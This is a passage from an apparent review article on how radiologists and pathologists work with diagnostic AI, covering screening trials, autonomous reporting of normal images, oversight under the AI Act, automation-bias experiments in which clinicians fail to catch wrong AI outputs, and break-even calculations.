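The adjustment matters because some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, which left the control group with a larger share of suspicious cases. The unadjusted rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. Much of the adjusted gain was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts that does not always become dangerous.

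### AI sorting examinations by risk

Software can also decide how many people read an examination. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial's detection results for 105,915 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading.

An AI-supported examination went through these steps:

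1. The software, Transpara 1.7, gave the examination a risk score.
2. One radiologist, or two if the score was 10, read the images knowing the score but not seeing any marks.
3. At the end of the reading, the radiologist turned on the marks, which were available for scores of 8 and above.
4. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her or referred the case to a consensus meeting. For the roughly 1% of examinations with the highest scores, the instruction was to recall unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

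AI-supported screening found 338 cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women), compared with 262 (5.0 per 1,000) in ordinary screening. False positives were almost equal, at 772 with AI and 765 without. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, a reduction of 44.2%. Their reading time probably fell by less, because the examinations read by one fewer radiologist were mostly the quick ones.

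A higher detection rate could mean only that the programme found more harmless cancers. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI arrangement counted as "non-inferior", but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

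Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These are good results, but they come from one Swedish region with one make of mammography machine and 16 mostly experienced radiologists.

Radiologists can readily correct false alarms under this arrangement. They recalled only 38.9% of the women with the highest scores, despite the instruction. Missed cancers are a greater worry, because an examination with a low score has only one reader, who already knows the score. The researchers showed the score deliberately, hoping that what they call a "beneficial bias" would reduce false alarms on low-risk images. The same bias could make a reader less likely to find a cancer that the software has missed.

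*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that version 1.7 of the model gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, about 13% of these cancers would have had only one reader with the older version and about 6% with the newer one. A hospital that sorts by risk should therefore send a random sample of low-scoring examinations to a second reader who does not see the score.

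### AI as one of two readers

In a programme with double reading, software can replace one of the two radiologists. The remaining radiologist reads without seeing the AI result, so the human reading stays independent. Any case that either one flags is settled in a consensus discussion, where false flags can be dismissed. The radiologist can catch a cancer that the software misses, but a cancer that both miss goes undetected.

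Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) tested this in the ScreenTrustCAD study at a Stockholm hospital, reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists and an AI tool from Lunit, which helped fund the study, read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's results. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it with the AI's marks and scores in front of them. Since nearly every examination had all three readings, the researchers could calculate what each combination of readers would have found.

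| Initial readers | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Recalled without cancer | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 1,379 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 1,295 | 261 |
| AI only | 3,162 | 861 | 615 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 1,447 | 269 |

One radiologist with AI found slightly more cancers than two radiologists and made slightly fewer recalls, but had 21% more cases to discuss. The study cannot show which combination would have left fewer interval cancers, because all the women had the same three readings.

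Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, calculated that reading screening mammograms takes up about 9% of radiologists' working time at Norwegian breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would therefore free only about 4.5% of their time, even though it would halve the number of readings.

Extra recalls could easily use up the time saved. The researchers assumed that a reading takes one minute and a recall takes one hour of a radiologist's time. On these assumptions, dropping one reading for each of the roughly 247,000 women Norway screened in 2024 would save about 4,100 hours. A rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.8% would cancel that saving by adding 4,100 recalls.

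### Trial results and the correction of AI errors

| | MASAI | PRAIM | ScreenTrustCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised trial | Observational; radiologists chose when to use AI | All readers assessed the same women |
| Use of AI | Sorting by risk, with marks at the end of the reading | "Normal" tags before the reading, alerts after it | Replacing one of two readers |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 (adjusted) | 4.7 and 4.5 |
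| Recalls per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 20.9 and 19.4 | 37.4 and 38.3 (adjusted) | 28.0 and 29.3 |
| Change in number of readings | 44% fewer | None | 50% fewer |

All three studies measured the combined performance of people and software. That is the right measure for deciding whether an arrangement is good for patients, but it does not show how often people correct the software.

Suppose 100 women have cancer. Radiologists working alone find 75 of them, and the software flags 85. If the radiologists accept every result from the software, detection rises to 85 and a trial would correctly show an improvement, even though the radiologists corrected none of the software's 15 misses.

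To measure how well clinicians correct AI errors, researchers need the catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that the clinician corrects in the final decision. Calculating it requires knowing every case the software got wrong. In PRAIM, radiologists found 20 cancers in exams the software had tagged "normal", but nobody yet knows how many more they missed, because the study's follow-up was too short to count interval cancers. A hospital can therefore cite MASAI as evidence for using Transpara to sort exams by risk, but not as evidence that its own radiologists effectively catch the tool's errors.

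### AI clearing normal images alone

The hardest case is software that reports an image as normal without any clinician looking at it. At least two products have European certification for this. ChestLink reports on chest X-rays without abnormalities, and its developer, Oxipit, describes it in *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* as the first approved product to make diagnoses autonomously. The imaging company Sectra now owns Oxipit, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*. In September 2026, Vara obtained certification for AI-only reports on normal breast screening examinations in 32 European countries, according to Blake (2026) in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*.

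These certificates do not override national law. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the UK radiation regulations currently prohibit AI-only reporting because they require a human operator. The certificates also do not cover other tools. MammoScreen's US clearance, for example, does not allow it to replace a clinician's full review.

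The main argument for these products is the shortage of radiologists. Nash and colleagues put the UK shortfall at 30% and estimate that 330,000 X-rays have gone more than 30 days without a report. Without an AI report, the patients in this backlog face a long wait. Clearing normal images quickly would also give radiologists more time for patients who are ill.

In the PRAIM study of breast screening, Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. The AI group would have missed 20 of its 1,679 cancers, which radiologists found in those examinations, but 1,885 women without cancer would have avoided a recall. Reading all the tagged examinations twice takes roughly 3,400 hours, at an average of 39 seconds per reading. The calculation may understate the number of missed cancers, because the radiologists had seen the tags and may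 have overlooked cancers that they would have found without the tags.

For chest X-rays, developers can set the threshold so that the software clears an image only when it rates the image as very likely to be normal. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which sensitivity was above 99% but specificity was only 28% to 67%, so people still have to read many normal images. Oxipit estimates that its ChestLink software can automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting. The company first runs the software on a customer's past X-rays, sometimes a couple of years' worth, to estimate the share it could clear.

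"Normal" is also hard to define. A healed rib fracture may be unremarkable in one study and abnormal in another. A patient with a normal image may still need further tests. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan despite a normal chest X-ray. Software that analyses only the image cannot recommend that scan.

### Whether auditing a sample counts as human oversight

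Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the software has cleared. Suppose a hypothetical department takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, half of them abnormal, and uses a tool with 99% sensitivity and 40% specificity. The tool would clear 4,000 normal X-rays and 100 abnormal ones. If radiologists read a random 5% of these 4,100 images, they would find about 5 of the 100 errors.

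This would help the department notice that a tool had become much worse and stop using it, but it would not help the other 95 patients.

The AI Act does not make clear whether such an audit is enough. Article 14 does not expressly require a person to check each result, and an audit fits its provisions on monitoring and stopping the system. The provision on overriding a particular output is harder to satisfy, because a person cannot sensibly override a report on an image that no one has seen. Hovda and colleagues think the Act requires humans to oversee AI decisions in health care, but they add that oversight under the Act still needs to be defined and might eventually allow AI alone to read low-risk mammograms.

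The better reading is that a sample audit is necessary for overseeing these products but not sufficient. A hospital would have a much stronger case if the doctor who requested the X-ray received a report clearly labelled as AI-generated, knew the patient's symptoms, and could get a radiologist to read the image the same day. This would give the doctor real power to question a single result, but only when something about the patient gave cause for doubt. Nash and colleagues include a request for radiologist review in their proposed workflow.

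If AI alone clears normal images, radiologists who see only the abnormal ones may lose their sense of what normal looks like, and trainees would get less practice in recognising it. Nash and colleagues propose mixing some normal images back into the worklist, which would also help with the audit.

### Whether AI alone can outperform the pair

Some people go further and argue that when the software is better than the clinician, adding the clinician makes the result worse. The reasoning is simple arithmetic. Let *e* be the share of cases that the tool gets wrong, *c* the clinician's catch rate, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the clinician wrongly overrules. The pair makes fewer errors than the tool alone only if:

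*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If the tool is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases and the clinician corrects half of those errors, wrongly overruling 10 of the 980 correct outputs would cancel the benefit. If the tool is wrong in 200 cases, correcting half would prevent 100 errors, and the clinician could wrongly overrule up to 100 correct outputs before doing net harm. Clinicians therefore have to be more selective about when they disagree as tools improve.

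In ScreenTrustCAD, using a radiologist alongside AI for the initial reading found 15 more cancers than using AI alone, but led to 680 more recalls of women without cancer. This seems to support the argument, because the radiologist added more errors than they prevented. But the formula gives equal weight to a missed cancer and a needless recall, which are not equally harmful. A screening programme has to decide whether finding one more cancer is worth about 45 more false recalls, compared with an average of between 5 and 6 in ordinary double reading. It could reasonably decide that it isn't, but that judgement depends on values as well as accuracy.

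The "AI only" strategy also depended heavily on people. The software flagged 2,916 women who did not receive a cancer diagnosis, and the radiologists in the consensus discussion recalled only 615 of them. Without that discussion, there would have been about twice as many false recalls as with two radiologists. The study is stronger evidence for removing the initial human reading in that setting than for removing humans altogether.

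Another objection is that clinicians use information the software lacks. In MASAI's AI group, 169 of the 1,110 recalls were due to symptoms the women reported. Dembrower and colleagues would require any AI-only reading to take account of symptoms, earlier cancers and previous mammograms.

Average accuracy may not carry over to a new hospital either. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, found a pooled AUC of about 0.89 for software alone, but estimated that the AUC in a new setting could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. The review concludes that the evidence does not support replacing radiologists with autonomous AI. A fault in one widely used product could also affect every hospital that uses it at once, whereas individual radiologists tend to make different mistakes.

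The argument is still a good reason not to add a human reader just for appearance. A radiologist who rarely catches an error and often overrules correct results wastes time and harms patients. By contrast, in Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues' *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), the software alone was right for 74.0% of breasts, and decisions after a radiologist's review were right for 80.8%. That software was less accurate than the radiologists, so their review had more room to improve the results. A hospital has to measure whether human review helps, because that depends on the tool, the readers and the threshold.

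### Choosing an arrangement

The tool's intended purpose limits how large a role a hospital can give it, so the table starts from that purpose.

| Intended purpose | Suitable arrangement | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Putting urgent scans first | AI changes only the order of the worklist | Every scan still gets its usual reading, within a fixed time |
| Marking or scoring findings for a clinician who reads every image | AI shown after a first opinion if the software allows it, otherwise during the reading | Enough time for a full search; no reduction in the number of readers |
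| Sorting examinations into single and double reading | Sorting by risk | Threshold tested on local images; two readers when the software fails to give a score; second readings of a sample of low-scoring examinations |
| Acting as an independent reader in a double-reading programme | AI replaces one of two readers | The radiologist reads without seeing the AI result; staff have time for extra discussions; the recall rate stays under review |
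| Reporting normal images without a clinician | AI-only clearance, for the image types and patients that the certificate covers | National law permits it; random audits; quick human review on request; patients with worrying symptoms go to a radiologist |
| Unclear about who must read the images | A clinician reads every image in full | The manufacturer clarifies the purpose in writing before the hospital removes any reader |

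## Whether clinicians catch wrong AI results

Researchers measure how many wrong AI results clinicians correct by giving them cases with known diagnoses, including some that the software gets wrong. In these experiments, clinicians catch from about a fifth to more than nine tenths of the errors, depending on their experience, the difficulty of the cases, and whether the software missed a disease or raised a false alarm.

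### An experiment with planted errors

For their much-cited 2023 paper, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

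| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column shows the catch rate. On average, inexperienced radiologists corrected two or three of the 12 wrong suggestions, and very experienced ones corrected five or six. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could lead to a needless biopsy.

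The experiment had no round without suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged anyway. But they rated about 80% of the other mammograms correctly, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Choosing the wrong category doesn't always lead to the wrong decision, because categories 4 and 5 both normally lead to a biopsy. A system that is wrong 30% of the time is also much worse than a hospital would accept. In a more recent study from Milan, readers followed deliberately wrong advice in only about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

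### Cancers that a commercial tool missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested readers on real errors made by a commercial product. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with Lunit's software, which marked every region it scored 10 or more out of 100. The software had correctly flagged 26 cancers and missed 14. It had also wrongly flagged 14 healthy women and correctly left 6 unflagged.

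Readers' median sensitivity for the 14 cancers the software missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. Their eyes also settled on the image slightly less often, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47.

For the 14 healthy women with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests why wrong marks might have helped. Without AI, six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on a normal mammogram for recall, but with AI only two did, even though the software displayed three marks. The marks had low scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured readers who had already noticed something suspicious.

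Both results are harder to interpret because all the readers did the unaided round first. The results could reflect the effect of AI, other changes in those six weeks, or both. Memory and practice would normally improve the second reading, so they are unlikely to explain the fall in sensitivity. But if readers had simply become more reluctant to recall women, sensitivity would have fallen and specificity risen, as happened here.

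*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers' eye movements changed only in cases where the AI was wrong. A general change of habit should have affected the other cases too, so this finding supports the researchers' view that the software caused the fall, although the changes in eye movement were small. The design would have been stronger if half the readers had started with AI. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested one company's product, had few cases that the AI had correctly left unflagged, and used readers with little experience of AI.

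They suggest that manufacturers should concentrate on reducing misses, because readers may dismiss false marks. But readers using AI still wrongly recalled about 61% of the healthy women the software flagged. Lowering the threshold to catch more cancers would also add marks, and median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

### When second readers were more critical of software

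Sossavi and colleagues found that radiologists can be more critical of software than of each other. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first opinion in each case came at random from either software or another radiologist. When first opinions were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the opinion came from software (odds ratio 2.14, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15).

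Most of this advantage came from dismissing false alarms. The second readers corrected 63% of the software's false marks on benign macrocalcifications (larger specks of calcium), but only 21% of those on benign masses.

The readers had good reason to be sceptical. The researchers had told them how accurate the software was and how it typically failed, and it raised more false alarms than the radiologists did. When readers knew whether the first opinion came from a person or from software, the share of cases in which they corrected an error rose from 13.6% to 19.1%. Their scepticism also led them to dismiss 13 correct marks on cancers.

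People also follow wrong advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whether or not it had the AI label. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that its staff will be more careful with a result because it came from a computer.

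### Shared mistakes and induced mistakes in pathology

A clinician who agrees with a wrong AI result may have followed it or may have made the same mistake independently. The share of wrong results that clinicians catch does not show which happened, but an experiment in which clinicians read each case both with and without AI can.

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. The pathologists still reached the right answer in 26 of those 120 (22%) and gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 93. In 81 of those 93, the same pathologist was also wrong without AI, so the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one in only 12.

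The catch rate was therefore low mainly because those cases were hard for both people and software. With AI assistance, the pathologists' overall accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, or about 450 more correct readings. They still got about 440 assisted readings wrong, while the AI got 120 wrong, so the software alone would have done better on these cases. Most of the pathologists' remaining errors must have come from rejecting correct AI results.

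*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment with eight pathologists and 115 biopsy slides from the larynx, or voice box. AI assistance raised sensitivity for invasive cancer from 82.7% to 88.8%. The software missed the cancer on six slides. In the 48 AI-assisted readings of those slides, the pathologists found the cancer 29 times (60%) and missed it 19 times. In five of the 19, they had recognised the cancer without AI. The software had labelled all six results as low-confidence, but less experienced pathologists still followed some of them.

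Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first without AI (as in the study by Taib and colleagues) and two weeks later with it. In 38 of 560 readings (7%), the experts gave up a correct first estimate and followed wrong AI advice. This was no more common under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

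### The right category and the wrong decision

Clinicians can judge a finding correctly and still let a wrong AI result change what they do about it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents in Ankara 15 invented breast cases. Each case included an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either reasonable or deliberately wrong. The residents chose a BI-RADS category and then recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan.

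Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimates were reasonable and 45.3% when they were wrong. Advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 90.7% with reasonable estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones. Early-stage residents' scores dropped most for cancers, from 92% to 48%.

The residents chose the right category in 93 of the 150 cases with wrong estimates. In 18 of those 93 (19%), they still changed their recommendation to match the AI. For example, a resident might correctly classify a mass as suspicious, then see a low risk estimate and recommend a follow-up scan instead of a biopsy. An audit that looked only at the category would count this as a caught error, although the patient would have missed the biopsy.

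The residents read text descriptions instead of viewing images, so the experiment tested their decisions but not their ability to find a lesion. They completed an online form without supervision, and the correct answers were based on expert opinion rather than biopsy results. The difference between the two groups is large enough to take seriously, but 10 residents in each group are too few to estimate it precisely.

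### Chest imaging

Recent chest studies suggest that AI can make radiologists faster and more confident without making them more accurate. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment by Lemke and colleagues in Munich. Five radiologists with one to six years' experience read the X-rays of 1,200 consecutive patients five times, once without AI and once with each of four commercial tools. No tool consistently improved accuracy. For nodules and for fluid around the lungs, some radiologists did worse with certain tools than without AI, because they produced more false positives.

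Three of the five radiologists read faster with AI, saving a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four were more confident. A department therefore can't treat its radiologists' confidence as evidence that they are catching errors. Because the patients were consecutive, the mix of cases was more realistic than in most experiments, but the study measured overall accuracy rather than how often the radiologists caught AI errors.

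*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, compared people's answers before and after they saw the AI result. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points. Participants committed to an answer before seeing the AI result, which may have limited the fall in accuracy.

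Experience also helped in an experiment with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, Song and colleagues had 10 readers diagnose 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from a model. Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54), while a more persuasive rationale increased them. In one case, the model gave a convincing but wrong diagnosis of synovial sarcoma for a chest wall tumour, and four of five readers accepted it.

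### Errors in draft reports

AI-drafted reports can miss findings or include false ones. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large comparison of chest X-ray reports. Evaluators recorded missed findings in 18.5% of ratings of AI drafts and 17.8% of ratings of radiologists' reports. For false findings, the figures were 11.3% and 9.7%. Anyone who edits these drafts therefore has to look for omissions more often than for false statements.

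Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, tested whether radiologists correct errors in draft reports. They planted one to three errors in half of the drafts for 20 chest CT scans. One radiologist and two residents edited either a draft or a standard template. With the drafts, median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds, and the final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors, compared with 0.38 with the template.

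The difference in errors was not statistically significant, and three readers are too few to establish that drafts are safe. The study gives no catch rate because it counted all the significant errors left in the final reports, not the share of planted errors that readers removed. Several of the researchers worked for a company that develops radiology AI. A larger study of drafts in routine use also found faster reporting with no loss of clinical quality, according to HealthDay's *Generative AI model for draft radiological reporting improves documentation efficiency* (2025).

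Checking may become less thorough with practice. In an experiment by Hong and colleagues, five radiologists edited AI drafts for 756 chest X-rays in seven batches. The time per X-ray fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts approved unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, according to *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* quotes the researchers as saying this suggests growing confidence in the drafts. If the drafts had not improved, radiologists were either making fewer unnecessary edits or letting more errors through, and it is impossible to tell which from acceptance rates alone.

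### Why misses are harder to catch than false alarms

The table compares catch rates in the experiments that reported misses and false alarms separately.

| Experiment | Misses caught | False alarms caught |
|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues | 39% (71% without AI) | 39% (21% without AI) |
| Sossavi and colleagues, errors by software and human first readers combined | 20 of 52 (38%) | 193 of 394 (49%) |
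| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, invasive cancer | 29 of 48 (60%) | All, on three slides |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, early-stage residents | 12 of 25 (48%) | 12 of 25 (48%) |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, advanced residents | 24 of 25 (96%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A radiologist can check a false alarm by looking at the marked spot, but can find a cancer the AI missed only by searching the whole image. Eye-tracking data from Taib and colleagues suggest that radiologists also search less when the AI marks nothing.

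The Ankara experiment fits this explanation. When the AI missed a cancer, it gave an explicit low risk estimate, such as 20%, so residents had a specific claim to question, as they did with false alarms. Early-stage residents caught misses and false alarms equally often.

Omissions in text cause similar difficulties. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from conversations with patients, points out that finding an omission requires noticing what is missing. A clinician who was present may remember what the patient said, but a radiologist editing a draft report has no such memory.

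False alarms can still mislead readers, especially inexperienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On scans with false AI marks, inexperienced readers chose the rating "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers chose it in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

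Further tests normally correct a false alarm, but a missed cancer can go undetected for months. In a trial of AI for prioritising chest X-rays at five NHS hospitals, the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was about 45 days. When both the AI and the radiologist had initially missed the cancer, it was 177 days, according to UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*.

### What enriched test sets do to the results

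Two thirds of the women in the study by Taib and colleagues had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. Without this higher proportion of cancers, a study of a tool that misses 9 cancers in every 10,000 screening examinations would need about 55,000 examinations to include 50 misses.

Enrichment probably inflates how often readers catch the AI's misses. People overlook rare targets more often than common ones, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. A reader who finds cancer in every second or third test case will keep looking, whereas a screening radiologist may see 150 healthy women in a row. Sossavi and colleagues warn that enrichment may have made their readers more vigilant, and that hospitals should not expect the same correction rates in routine screening.

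Using AI to remove the most obviously normal examinations would hardly change this. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that if 0.4% of screened women have cancer, removing half of the examinations raises the rate among the rest only to 0.8%.

How often the AI is wrong also matters. Lunit's software was wrong on 28 of the 60 test cases, so an attentive reader could have learned to distrust it. In routine screening, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see only four or five cancers that the tool had missed, and would probably come to trust it much more.

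Other features of these experiments may exaggerate the harm. Planted errors can be more extreme than those of a real product, readers who are new to a tool may not yet know when to doubt it, and readers in a test know that no patient will suffer from their decisions. It is therefore hard to say whether the catch rate in a given hospital is higher or lower than in the laboratory. Some fields have hardly any evidence. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review from October 2026, found no comparable experiment that gave deliberately wrong AI suggestions to people performing ultrasound scans.

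### The break-even point

A tool whose errors clinicians rarely catch is not necessarily harmful, because it may also help them find disease they would otherwise miss. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tested readers on 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and found higher average accuracy with AI. One of its researchers, Gommers, told RSNA that the risk from wrong AI information is relatively low, because AI can read mammograms as well as radiologists. A hospital needs to consider how often readers correct the tool's errors as well as how often the tool is wrong, and Gommers's argument covers only the second.

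Let *m* be the share of cancers that the tool misses. Let *u* be the share of those missed cancers that readers find without AI, and *a* the share that they find with it. Using the tool then loses *m* × (*u* − *a*) of all cancers. To make up for this, readers must find more of the cancers that the tool does flag, which are a share 1 − *m* of the total. The required increase in detection among them is:

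*g* = *m* × (*u* − *a*) / (1 − *m*)

Suppose that 10,000 women attend screening, 60 have cancer, and the tool misses 9 of the 60, or 15%. The sensitivities from Taib and colleagues give this result:

1. Without AI, readers find 71% of the 9 missed cancers, or about 6.4.
2. With AI, they find 39% of the 9, or about 3.5.
3. Using the tool therefore loses about 2.9 cancers.
4. To break even, readers must find 2.9 more of the other 51 cancers, which means raising detection among them by about 5.6 percentage points.

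If readers find 90% of those 51 cancers without AI, they need to find almost 96% with it for the tool to break even. If they already find 95% without it, they miss only two or three, so the tool cannot break even however well it works.

The next table gives the required increase for other values. The columns show how far AI reduces the readers' sensitivity on the cancers it misses.

| Cancers the tool misses | 10-point fall | 20-point fall | 32-point fall |
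|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 1.1 points | 1.7 points |
| 15% | 1.8 points | 3.5 points | 5.6 points |
| 25% | 3.3 points | 6.7 points | 10.7 points |

The 32-point fall comes from 10 readers and 14 selected cancers, most of which a typical reader could find unaided, so a hospital should not record it as a property of the tool. In the lung pathology experiment, by contrast, pathologists working alone were wrong in at least 81 of the 120 readings where the AI later erred. If clinicians would miss most of these cases anyway, a wrong AI result can do little additional harm.

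The MASAI trial suggests that a screening programme can gain more from AI than it loses from the software's errors, because sensitivity rose by 6.7 percentage points across all cancers, including those the software missed. That result comes from a comparison with double reading and may not apply to a single radiologist who sees the software's marks from the start. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) considers the benefit in trials such as MASAI demonstrated, but treats reader experiments on wrong AI results as a signal that needs further testing.

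The formula counts only cancers found, so a hospital has to consider needless recalls separately. It also treats all cancers alike, although a small invasive cancer that a reader overlooks may be more dangerous than an early one that the tool helps to find. The women who benefit are not the same as those who are harmed. Even if the tool leaves the total number of cancers found unchanged in this example, about three women in every 10,000 have a missed cancer that a radiologist working without the tool would have found.

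## Helping clinicians catch more errors

A department can try to help clinicians catch more errors by changing what the software shows, when it shows it, or how they prepare for its mistakes. Researchers have tested some of these changes on radiologists and others only on volunteers without medical training. A few are supported mainly by common sense.

### Heatmaps and other explanations

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software's score. In principle, a radiologist can distrust a high score if the colour lies over healthy tissue, or a low score if a suspicious spot is left uncoloured. Conti and colleagues regard such explanations as a key to better cooperation between radiologists and AI.

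Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues tested the idea in *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (2026), the Milan study in which readers followed wrong advice about a third of the time. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, first without AI, then with a suggested BI-RADS category, and finally with the category and a heatmap. Without telling the readers, the researchers shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category. Readers saw half of these wrong suggestions before deciding and the other half after recording their own opinion.

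| | AI alone | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown first: reader followed the wrong suggestion | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Own opinion first: reader gave up a correct category for the wrong suggestion | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The least experienced readers benefited most from heatmaps. When they saw the AI's suggestion first, they followed 41.7% of the wrong suggestions without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. Even with heatmaps, the most experienced readers still followed about one in six wrong suggestions.

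These results probably make heatmaps look more useful than they are. The heatmap round always came last, so readers had already seen every mammogram twice and had practised with the AI once. The researchers also created the errors artificially by altering the AI's suggestion. The heatmap presumably still showed what the model had responded to, so the two may have visibly disagreed. When a real product makes a mistake, its score and heatmap come from the same faulty analysis.

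Earlier experiments were less encouraging. The radiologists tested by Dratsch and colleagues could also display a heatmap (the screen is pictured in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*), yet the inexperienced ones corrected only a fifth of the wrong suggestions. In a 2023 experiment in JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with their chest X-rays. Without AI, 73% of the clinicians' diagnoses were correct. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added heatmaps, which highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small improvement could easily be due to chance.

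Prinster and colleagues (Radiology, 2024) compared two kinds of AI explanation among 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. One kind marked the important area on the patient's image, and the other showed similar images from earlier patients. When the AI was right, physicians were 92.8% accurate with the marked area and 85.3% accurate with the similar images. When the AI was wrong, physicians were right only about a quarter of the time with either kind.

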